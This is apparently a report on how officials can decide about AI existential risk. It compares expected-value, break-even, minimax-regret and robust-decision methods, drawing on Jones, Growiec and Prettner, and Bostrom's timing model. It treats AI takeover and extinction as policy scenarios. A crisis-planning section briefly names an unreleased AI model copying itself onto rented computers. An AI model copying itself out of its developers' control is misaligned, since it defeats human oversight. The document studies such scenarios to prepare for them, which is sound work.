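Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the outcome will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He had not found anyone using Belief and Plausibility for AI risk, so there is no record of these measures changing officials' decisions. A hypothetical case can still show when they should change a decision.

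Suppose an official can license advanced AI now, or first spend a year and £20 million on tests. Her advisers put the risk at 25%. If their triplet is [0.25, 0.75, 0], they claim to know everything relevant, so she would learn nothing from the tests and should decide now. If it is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the probability is still 25%, but almost all the evidence is missing. The tests could then change the estimate a lot, so she has a reason to pay for them or to choose a licence she can later withdraw.

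If she had to make a final decision today and went by expected loss, they would not change her decision, because both triplets give the same probability. She might treat the two triplets differently under a more cautious decision rule.

She can also use the answers to decide whom to question next. If the two groups had equal Belief, another briefing on how AI might kill everyone would do little to resolve their disagreement. She should ask the sceptics for their evidence that it won't.

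Plausibility is a poor guide to how much to spend. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may motivate "more aggressive policy action", but even a far-fetched danger has a Plausibility of 100% if nobody has studied it. An official who acted on that number alone would rank the least-studied danger first. She will get most of the benefit by asking the two questions in ordinary words, without using the combination rules.

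### A statement for a minister

Researchers who study risk in other fields have worked on how to report such answers. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, draw on this work to recommend that assessors give a range of probabilities, compare it with something familiar such as coin tosses, and say whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. "Weak" describes what anyone knows about the subject, and a careful assessment can still deserve the label. Wilson and colleagues developed their advice for hiring software and have yet to test their proposed report card on readers, but the format suits a disagreement about catastrophe. A note on the two groups might read:

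Experts disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that humanity dies out or that civilisation collapses and never recovers. In one study, a sceptical group put the chance at about 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The knowledge behind both figures is weak, because nobody has observed such an event and no tested model predicts one. The concerned group points out that more intelligent beings have driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics answer that sweeping changes are usually slow, and they distrust long chains of theoretical argument. Past forecasting accuracy does not show which group to trust. Two standard ways of averaging the figures give about 2% and 13%, so quoting either as the experts' view would be misleading. This disagreement is no reason to delay a decision that would be the same at 0.1% and at 25%. For other decisions,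 policymakers need to consider what they could learn before they have to decide and what would be lost by waiting.

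## Calculating costs and benefits with an estimate

When the right decision depends on whether a probability is 0.1% or 25%, a minister needs a way to turn the estimate into a choice. Economists usually multiply the probability of each outcome by its value. Three recent attempts to do this for AI reached very different conclusions. One economist concludes that the United States should spend about a twentieth of its income on reducing the risk from AI. Two others find that a wise planner would refuse the most advanced AI if it carried more than a 0.28% chance of extinction. A philosopher finds that launching superintelligence would lengthen the expected lives of people now alive even if the chance of everyone dying were 96%. The 0.28% limit and the philosopher's limit of about 97% come from assumptions about what people stand to gain and lose, and don't depend on anyone's p(doom).

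### Expected value and the value of a statistical life

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A family whose $300,000 house has a 1% chance of burning down faces an expected loss of $3,000. By this measure, the family should pay $1,000 for a sprinkler system that removes the whole risk, but not for one that only cuts the risk to 0.8%, because that saves just $600 on average. The calculation therefore requires the probability of the loss both with and without the precaution.

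Governments use the value of a statistical life to include deaths in such a calculation. Suppose each of 1,000 workers would give up $10,000 in pay to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of dying at work. Together they would give up $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so economists say that these workers value a statistical life at $10 million. The figure describes what people will pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person. It becomes less reliable as the risks grow, since few workers could find $5 million to avoid a one in two chance of death.

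### Paying to reduce the risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it as given that companies will build advanced AI and calculates what it would be worth paying to make it safer. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person. That is more than the $85,000 or so that the country produces per person in a year. The sum is less strange than it looks, because it protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 of them. If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, the country could spread the payment over 20 years at $5,000 a person, which is a little under 6% of GDP. Jones puts it at about 5%.

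This is the most that safety could be worth, because it is the value of removing the whole risk. Spending 5% of GDP a year for twenty years would cost $85,000 a person, so the programme would have to reduce the one-percentage-point risk by at least 0.85 points to justify its cost. A programme that reduced the risk by only a tenth of a point would be worth $10,000 a person, or about 0.6% of GDP a year over the same period.

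Jones compares the risk from AI to the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of around 0.3%, so a large sacrifice to avoid a 1% risk would have a precedent. He doesn't want to rely on the analogy, because the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. A model he helped build in 2020 implied that avoiding the pandemic would have been worth 28% of GDP. The sacrifice also didn't eliminate the risk, since the disease still killed 1.3 million Americans. And people could see the death counts every day, whereas with AI they would have to act on an estimate.

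To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones builds a model in which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The risk that remains is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)],

where

- δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything,
- φ is the share of that risk that money can remove,
- ξ is the share of the removable part that one full year's GDP would eliminate,
- T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and
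- s is the share of GDP that the country spends each year.

In his central case, the risk is 1%, both shares are one half and T is ten years. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He has no measurements of how effectively spending would reduce the risk, so he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, because the risk was small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

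The central result does not fit the $100,000 calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the paper's March 2025 version, where the formula counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but only about one year of lost consumption. With the full cost included, the same formula gives zero spending at a 1% risk and about 16% of GDP a year at Hubinger's 10%.

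Some spending may still be justified in a country facing a 1% risk, because the formula assumes that even the first dollars do only moderate good, while a neglected field may still have cheap opportunities. Spending 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost $850 a person and would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about one in 12,000. That makes a modest research budget much easier to defend than 5% of GDP, though officials would still need some reason to think the research would work.

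### Accepting risk for faster growth

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) calculate how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept for the growth that AI might bring. The planner chooses between two futures. In one, people keep control of the important decisions, AI poses no threat, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over those decisions. With probability p it kills everyone immediately, and otherwise consumption grows by 30% a year forever.

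Let W₀ be the total wellbeing in the first future and W₁ the total in the second if it goes well. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

p = 1 − W₀ / W₁.

Both totals discount the future by 3% a year, so that wellbeing next year counts for about 3% less than wellbeing now. The result then depends on how much wellbeing people get from consumption, for which Growiec and Prettner use a standard formula:

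u(C) = (C^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ).

C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, the level below which people die. θ measures risk aversion, and the higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. In the baseline, θ is 1.5, which makes wellbeing, u(C), equal to 2 − 2/√C. A person at subsistence has a wellbeing of zero, the same as if they were dead, and nobody can reach 2, however rich they become.

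With these values, W₀ is about 66.429 and W₁ about 66.615, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and discussion give 0.28%.) The two totals are so close because people in the model are already almost as well off as they can be. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which gives a wellbeing of 1.991 out of 2. Growth can add less than half a percent to that, while extinction would take all of it away. Even infinitely fast growth would raise the acceptable risk only to about 0.36%.

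The figure of 47,000 is not believable. Jones gives average American consumption as $56,000 a year, and nobody can live for a year on a 47,000th of that, which is about $1.20. If people today consumed 100 times what they need to survive, which is imaginable, the same calculation would give a limit of about 6%. So anyone who quotes 0.28% as the economists' safety standard is relying heavily on an assumption about how little people need to survive.

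The limit also depends on θ. It is 45% at θ = 1, where wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no ceiling, and about 0.001% at θ = 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behaviour find them. They concede that a number describing how people save and spread their consumption over time may be of little use in deciding how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

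Growiec and Prettner also calculate what safety would be worth. Even at θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. A government can't use this figure as a budget, because the planner's consumption grows by 30% a year. The eighth that remains would exceed today's consumption in about seven years. The calculation also assumes that the planner can simply buy safety. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in making AI safe. They may well be right, but they have no estimate of how much risk an extra billion dollars would remove.

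### Accepting risk for a longer life

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead of consumption, and only for people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a friendly superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). If launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens expected life when

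(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of the disease.

The inequality offers only two options, now or never. Since a patient can also wait for a better surgeon, Bostrom adds a model of timing. People die at a rate of m₀ = 2.5% a year before the launch and m₁ = 0.07% afterwards, while safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe at a rate r. The risk at which it becomes best to stop waiting follows from his equations:

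launch risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch risk is about 19%. If the risk is 50% today, launching immediately gives people 700 years of expected life. Waiting 9.4 years, until the risk has fallen to 19%, gives them about 910, even though a fifth of them die in the meantime. If research instead halved the risk each year, it would be best to wait about four years and launch at a risk of 3.4%.

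Once waiting is possible, 97% is no longer the relevant limit. A launch at 50% would pass the simple test and still give up 210 years of expected life per person. In Bostrom's results, long delays are best mainly when the risk starts high and falls slowly. In more detailed versions, he assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

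A gamble can lengthen expected life without being acceptable. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and according to a note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a full judgement would need to include other important factors. But he headed his table of limits "Acceptable AI-risk", so a hurried reader could easily miss the qualification. His x also covers only the death of everyone, so it isn't comparable with survey answers that include permanent disempowerment.

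### What opens the gap between 0.28% and 97%

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The rows marked "about" apply the papers' formulas to cases that are not in the papers' own tables.

| Assumptions | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|
| **Growiec and Prettner's baseline**: θ = 1.5, 30% growth, 3% discounting | 0.28% |
| θ = 2 | 0.001% |
| θ = 1 | 45% |
| θ = 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
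| 5% growth | 0.11% |
| Consumption starts at 100 times subsistence | about 6% |
| **Bostrom's simple case**: 1,400 years against 40, no discounting | 97% |
| 3% discounting | about 44% |
| AI adds only 20 years of life | 33% |
| AI adds only 20 years, with 3% discounting | about 15% |
| Waiting is possible and removes a tenth of the risk each year | about 19% |

The form of the utility function has the largest effect, and can move Growiec and Prettner's limit from one in 87,000 to almost anything. In his simple case, Bostrom values the thousandth extra year as much as the first, although he notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He later adds a little risk aversion. With the same kind of utility curve, someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years would accept about 42% for 1,400 years.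 Someone whose limit for doubling was 1% would accept about 5% for the 1,400 years.

Discounting makes Bostrom's gamble less attractive because nearly all of the 1,400 years lie far in the future, while the risk is immediate. Discounting matters much less in Growiec and Prettner's baseline, where the limit stays between 0.08% and 0.28% at every discount rate they tried.

The calculations also differ over whose lives count. Growiec and Prettner's planner cares about humanity's consumption over its whole existence. Ordinary deaths don't count as a loss, because the population carries on, so a cure for ageing would bring no benefit. Bostrom treats those deaths as the main reason to hurry, and counts human extinction as bad only because it kills the people alive at the time. Jones had already come across this difference in a 2024 paper, where quite large risks became worth taking once he assumed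 that AI would reduce mortality as well as raise growth.

### Testing the benefits

Claims of 30% growth and 1,400-year lives need evidence as much as a 10% chance of extinction does. Growiec and Prettner take their growth rate from Moore's Law, the historical trend in computing hardware, which they put at 20–30% a year. They assume that once machines can do all the work, the whole economy can grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots, and that energy and other inputs never limit growth. At 30% a year, compounded continuously, the average American's consumption would rise twentyfold in a decade, from $56,000 to $1.1 million. No country has ever grown that fast for ten years. Growiec and Prettner also cite economists who expect only a small or moderate boost from AI that remains limited to particular tasks.

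The growth rate hardly matters in their baseline, because a planner who gets so little from growth will refuse the gamble whether growth is 5% or 30%. But at θ = 1, cutting the growth rate to 5% lowers the acceptable risk from 45% to 9%.

The evidence for 1,400 years of life is weaker still. Bostrom's arithmetic is sound, and young adults really do die at about 0.07% a year, but no treatment has ever given old people the death rate of the young. He treats the cure as certain if the launch goes well. If b is the probability that a safe superintelligence delivers it, and people otherwise live out their 40 years, the test becomes

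(1 − x) × [1400b + 40(1 − b)] > 40.

A 10% chance of the cure gives a limit of 77%, a 1% chance gives 25%, and a 0.1% chance gives 3%. A person who thinks superintelligence could overcome every human defence has some reason to think it could also cure ageing, so b may not be tiny. But b deserves as much scrutiny as x, and surveys of AI researchers have not included a question about it.

The cure would also take time to reach people. In Bostrom's model the death rate falls on the day of the launch, but he expects little quick improvement from systems just short of superintelligence, because new medicines need long trials and then more years to spread around the world. If the same obstacles delayed the cure by 20 years after the launch, the limit with 3% discounting would drop from about 44% to about 21%. The average also doesn't show who benefits. If the cure reached only rich countries, people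 elsewhere would face the danger without gaining the extra years.

### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Critics say expected-value arguments about extinction have the same flaw as Pascal's, because a made-up probability can justify anything if the stakes are large enough.

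In 2013, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, a claim the mathematician Olle Häggström quotes in *Full speed ahead!*. Among eight billion living people, a reduction of that size saves 80 lives on average. The other 100 million or so lives in Bostrom's figure come from counting enormous numbers of people who might exist in the future. Häggström, who is very worried about AI, has written that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took such a claim literally as a guide to policy.

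Jones avoids the problem because his main calculation counts only people now alive and gives each life a finite value, and the optimal spending is zero when the risk is small enough or the precautions work badly enough. A 1% or 10% risk is also far too large to resemble Pascal's case, since people insure themselves against much less likely events. The objection still applies to anyone who says that the probability doesn't matter because the stakes are high. An opponent can reply with another made-up probability, such as the chance that a pause in AI will stop humanity from surviving some future plague, and the two arguments cancel out.

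Enormous benefits raise the same difficulty. At θ = 0.7, wellbeing has no ceiling, so the value of 30% growth forever is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Bostrom's 1,400 years of life are finite, but a 1% chance of them outweighs a 25% chance of immediate death. An official who rejects the wager as a reason for caution should also reject it as a reason to accept risk.

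### Risk without consent

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but the developers of superintelligence would impose its risks on everyone, including those who had refused. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for that of "a solid majority of the world's population". He doubts that they would give it. He expects that most people would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in 2030 for the chance of living to 1,000.

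In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who is evidently Bostrom points out that a patient who makes the final decision still wants to know the odds. Someone can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the calculation doesn't give any company or government the right to act on the result.

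Refusing to launch also harms people, if the benefits are real. A 75-year-old with cancer might gladly take a 20% risk, and a majority vote to wait would deny her that chance. Her case differs somewhat from that of a healthy person whom a launch would kill against his will, because the delay leaves her with an illness she already had, while the launch exposes him to a new danger. Ethicists have long disagreed about how much that difference matters, and no value of x can resolve the dispute. A legislator could treat consent as a separate condition, so that a proposal has to pass both the cost-benefit test and a vote.

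### People who do not exist yet

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applies its reasoning to earlier generations, arguing that if they had counted only themselves, they would have risked everything for a faint hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Replying to a different critic, a writer who is evidently Bostrom says he would not endorse counting only the living as his overall view, though it may be part of a more plausible view. Another commenter notes that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

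Suppose that, if humanity survives, there will be 100 future people for every person alive today, that each will live for 80 years, and that AI does nothing for them. That adds up to 8,000 future life-years for each living person, so the test becomes (1 − x) × (1400 + 8000) > 40 + 8000, and the limit falls from 97% to about 14%. The limit would rise again if AI also gave the future people much longer lives. But a launch 50 years from now could still give them those longer lives, so they would lose little by waiting, and they most need the launch to succeed. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake.

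The other two calculations give future people less weight than one might expect. Jones leaves them out of his main case, and his recommended spending almost doubles when he counts as many future people as living ones. Growiec and Prettner include all future consumption, but a 3% discount rate puts half of the total weight on the first 23 years.

### Life extension without superintelligence, and endless delay

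The choice between 40 years and 1,400 leaves out the possibility that ordinary medicine will lengthen lives. If medicine raised people's average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the simple limit would fall only from 97% to 93%. With 3% discounting, the limit would fall from about 44% to about 23%. If medicine could achieve everything that superintelligence could, superintelligence would offer no extra years to justify the risk.

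Bostrom considers the possibility of slower ageing in his timing models. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with no more risk of dying in the meantime than they now face in ten. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. Even without a breakthrough, the possibility of one is a reason to fund research on ageing, which would help today's patients and reduce the risk of dying while waiting for safer AI.

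The basic timing model avoids the problem of people who keep finding reasons to wait and never launch. Its launch risk of about 19% stays the same from year to year because births keep the population's average remaining life near 40 years. The launch date that is best today will therefore still be best when it arrives. If safety research stopped making progress, then under the model, launching would be best at any risk below 97%.

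Real decision-makers may behave differently. By the same formula, people with 100 years left should wait until the risk falls to 8%, while people with ten years left should launch at 48%. Bostrom notes that those in charge may never be very old or very ill, and that when the agreed date arrives, new leaders may have their own reasons to postpone it. He compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He expects competition between developers to prevent endless delay in most cases, but worries about a single dominant developer or an international body that can choose the date freely. An agreement to pause would therefore need to specify in advance what would end it.

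## Choosing a policy when no probability is agreed

An official deciding on a policy needs to know only whether an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify the policy, and people whose probability estimates differ a hundredfold can sometimes agree about that. When they can't, she can use rules from decision theory for choosing without an agreed probability. These rules still require judgement, mainly about which estimates to take seriously and which policies to compare.

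### Break-even probability

The break-even probability, p*, is the probability of catastrophe at which a policy's cost equals the expected loss it prevents:

p* = cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss).

Suppose the United States is considering a safety programme that costs $3 trillion over ten years, or about 1% of GDP. A catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, at $10 million for each statistical life. If the programme removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even at a probability of

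3 ÷ (0.1 × 3,400) = 0.9%.

If it removes only a hundredth of the risk, it breaks even at about 9%.

If the break-even point is 0.9%, the programme is worth its cost on the AI experts' estimate of 3% from the 2022 tournament, but not on the superforecasters' 0.38%. If it is 9%, the programme is not worth its cost on the experts' estimate either, and is only narrowly worth it on Hubinger's. A tenfold mistake about the programme's effectiveness therefore matters as much as a tenfold mistake about p(doom). Whatever the starting risk, the programme must lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points, or one chance in 1,100, to justify its cost.

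The estimate also has to cover the years in which the programme would provide protection. The experts' 3% estimate covered the period to 2100, and their medians for earlier dates imply only about 0.3% for the ten years to 2036. If the protection ends when the funding does, the 0.3% figure applies and the programme fails both tests. If the programme solves the problem permanently, the 3% estimate applies.

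A policy's cost should include the value of any benefits it delays. If a slowdown delayed medicines and caused 100,000 extra deaths, that would add $1 trillion to the cost and raise the break-even point from 0.9% to 1.2%. A policy that increases existential risk has no break-even point, because the share of risk it removes is negative. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI development would probably have this effect. If they are right, a higher p(doom) weakens the case for restrictions.

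Break-even analysis is most useful for cheap measures. If a system for reporting AI accidents cost $10 million a year and removed a thousandth of the risk, it would break even at a risk of about 0.003%. Someone who put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and someone who put it at 25% could both support the system, as long as they agreed that it would remove about a thousandth of the risk.

### Worst-case choice and minimax regret

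For more expensive policies, consider an invented example in which a catastrophe would cost 400 units and the official has three options:

- She can take no action.
- She can fund resilience measures, which help society withstand and recover from harm. They cost 1 unit and remove a fifth of the risk.
- She can slow AI development, which costs 8 units and removes three-fifths of the risk.

Her advisers put the risk at 0.1%, 3% and 25%. The expected loss from each policy is its cost plus 400 times the risk that remains. With a slowdown and a 25% risk, for example, it is 8 + 400 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 48. The table also shows the results if the slowdown costs 40 units. The figures in brackets are regrets, which measure how much worse each policy does than the best one at that level of risk.

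| Policy | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 3% | Risk is 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowdown costs 8** | | | | |
| No action | 0.4 (0) | 12 (1.4) | 100 (52) | 52 |
| Resilience | 1.3 (0.9) | 10.6 (0) | 81 (33) | 33 |
| Slowdown | 8.2 (7.8) | 12.8 (2.2) | 48 (0) | 7.8 |
| **Slowdown costs 40** | | | | |
| No action | 0.4 (0) | 12 (1.4) | 100 (20) | 20 |
| Resilience | 1.3 (0.9) | 10.6 (0) | 81 (1) | 1 |
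| Slowdown | 40.2 (39.8) | 44.8 (34.2) | 80 (0) | 39.8 |

Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that a decision-maker should begin by discarding any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. This step would rule out a second resilience plan that had the same effect as the first at twice the cost. It rules out none of the three policies in the table, because each is the best choice in one column. Dominitz and Manski say there is no single best way to choose among the remaining options. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who called situations with a best rule "rare and uninteresting".

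One rule is to plan for the worst case. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, defined a minimax solution as the choice that minimizes the largest expected loss. He thought it generally reasonable when the decision-maker has no probabilities for the possible states of the world. The largest losses in the upper half of the table are 100, 81 and 48, so an official who follows the rule chooses the slowdown.

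She also chooses the slowdown at a cost of 40, because 80 is less than 81. Her total cost is then one unit lower than with resilience if the risk is 25%, but almost 39 units higher if the risk is 0.1%. The economist John Harsanyi objected to this feature of the rule in 1975. He imagined someone choosing between a dull job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so a person who looks only at the worst case must take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

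Wald also showed that, under fairly general conditions, the minimax solution is what a person would choose if they believed the least favourable probabilities. In the table, an official who uses the worst-case rule because nobody can agree on a probability makes the same choice as if she were certain that the risk is 25%, the highest estimate on her list.

Minimax regret is less extreme. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), his review of Wald's work. The decision-maker finds each policy's largest regret and chooses the policy with the smallest one. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) treats the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for having chosen wrongly.

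*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. In Wald's example of a buyer who accepts or rejects a batch of goods, a correct decision costs nothing apart from the inspection, so losses and regrets are almost the same. But when a catastrophe is possible, even the best policy can leave a large expected loss. Minimax regret leaves out the part of the loss that no available policy could have prevented.

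If the slowdown costs 8, its largest regret is 7.8, against 52 and 33 for the other two options, so minimax regret also favours the slowdown. If it costs 40, the rule favours resilience, which has a largest regret of 1, against 39.8 for the slowdown. The choice switches from the slowdown to resilience at a cost of about 20.6. Two officials who both follow the rule and accept the same three estimates can therefore still disagree if one thinks a slowdown would cost 15 and the other thinks it would cost 25.

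### Who controls the answer

Only the lowest and highest estimates affect the minimax regret result in this example. The official could replace the 3% with 2% or 20%, or add a hundred estimates between the lowest and highest, without changing the result. If she removes the 25%, resilience becomes the best choice even when the slowdown costs only 8. Minimax regret then favours the slowdown at that cost only if the list includes an estimate above about 9.2%. Hubinger's 10% would be enough, so the choice of policy would depend on whether the list includes it.

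If the slowdown has a cost of 40, minimax regret selects it only when at least one estimate is above about 49%. Including either Irving's 50% or Yampolskiy's 99.99% would change the choice from resilience to the slowdown. The result doesn't depend on how many people hold an estimate or how good their reasons are, so one adviser with a very high estimate has as much influence as a thousand with lower ones. An official can exclude an extreme estimate because it is poorly supported, but she would then be judging probabilities again.

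The choice also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose the slowdown costs 25. The official then chooses resilience, because its largest regret is the smallest (16, against 24.8 for the slowdown). Now an adviser adds a complete ban on advanced AI, which costs 50 and removes all the risk. At a 25% risk the ban does better than any other policy, and the regret from choosing resilience rises to 31. The slowdown's largest regret is still 24.8, and the ban's is 49.6. Adding the ban, which the official rejects, therefore makes her switch from resilience to the slowdown. The statistician Herman Chernoff criticised minimax regret for this defect in 1954. This defect gives campaigners on either side a reason to propose extreme policies that they don't expect anyone to adopt.

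Calculating expected losses would require her to weigh the estimates openly. In the upper half of the table, resilience is better than no action at any risk above 1.25%, and the slowdown is better than resilience above 4.4%. The two averages of the sceptical and concerned groups' estimates given earlier, 1.8% and 12.6%, fall on opposite sides of 4.4%. The slowdown breaks even against no action at 3.3%, but resilience is still the better choice between 3.3% and 4.4%. Someone calculating a break-even probability should therefore compare the policy with the best alternative, which may not be inaction.

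Climate researchers use minimax regret with a longer list of possibilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests each candidate policy in 100 states of the world, drawn from different models, and selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It also selects by smallest average regret, which amounts to giving every state the same probability. Critics can inspect the climate models and argue about whether each belongs on the list, but they have much less to inspect for the 0.1% and 25% estimates for AI.

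### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a way of improving the list of policies before anyone chooses from it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for deep uncertainty, which they define as when analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. They look for a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, as judged by people with different values.

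The analyst first lists the actions available, the uncertain factors outside the decision-maker's control, the possible relationships between them, and the measures different people would use to judge success. A computer then works out how each policy performs in hundreds to millions of combinations. The analyst looks for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, changes the policy to deal with them, and runs the test again. Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computation is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions.

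Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment in the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies they tested, from staying on course to a crash effort, was robust. They had more success with a policy that sets an environmental target and relaxes it if the cost rises too far. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) calls this mechanism a safety valve.

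An analyst could test the three AI policies in the same way. Suppose the slowdown costs 25 and the parties will accept a policy only if its regret never exceeds 10. All three policies fail this test, but resilience fails only when the risk is above about 21%, so the analyst can look for a way to start with resilience and add a slowdown if evidence of a higher risk appears. The parties can adopt such a plan without agreeing on the risk today, as long as they agree on what would count as evidence of a higher risk.

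In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to what governments should be able to do in an AI emergency. Britain's preparations for an influenza pandemic, which topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020, did not allow for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start from a varied set of crises, such as an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented computers, and ask who would detect the problem and who would have the legal power to stop it.

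Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities and compared the rankings under five decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that held up in a full study, a government could begin preparing before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions met the standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. No capability had more than two raters, and the team says it treats the specific ranking as tentative.

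They also admit that leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral, because the mix of scenarios implicitly weights each kind of threat. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that American officials once used involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks. If half the scenarios in an AI scenario library were engineered pandemics, planners would prepare as if these made up half of the danger.

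### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with disputed dangers through the precautionary principle, whose versions vary widely in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a weak version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require regulators to act against any possible serious harm, or require anyone who proposes an activity to prove it is safe.

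The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every option. A regulator who delays a drug until it is proven safe risks the lives of patients who need it now. The strong version seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, especially when one danger is easy to picture.

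The same problem arises with AI. A strong precautionary principle would forbid building superintelligence because it might kill everyone. It would also forbid a slowdown, because China might take the lead, as Trump fears, or because people might die of diseases that AI could have cured. Someone who applies the principle only to extinction has already decided that extinction is the danger that matters most, which may be right but needs a separate argument.

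Sunstein defends narrower principles. One justifies paying something to keep options open when harm would be irreversible. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he also argues that planning for the worst case can make sense when regulators can't assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic, and avoiding it does not cost too much. The cost condition addresses Harsanyi's objection. It would allow the slowdown at 8 units but probably not at 40, where an official following the worst-case rule would pay 39 extra units to save one.

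Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AI risk estimates could help satisfy the first of Sunstein's conditions. If nobody can assign a reliable probability to an AI catastrophe, that is a reason to consider worst-case planning. They could reply that nobody can assign a reliable probability to an alien invasion either, and that a danger must be more than imaginable before a government restricts people because of it. The official must then decide whether the evidence makes AI catastrophe a realistic possibility, which requires some view of how likely it is, though not a precise number.

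### Resilience policies

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops this idea, which they call resilience. They favour research on AI risks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and technical expertise inside government, all of which would be useful against ordinary accidents and misuse as well as catastrophes.

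*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) offers another reason to spend money on resilience. It finds that existing efforts focus heavily on prevention, such as testing models and restricting their use. A government that relies on prevention alone has few ways to limit the harm when a test misses something.

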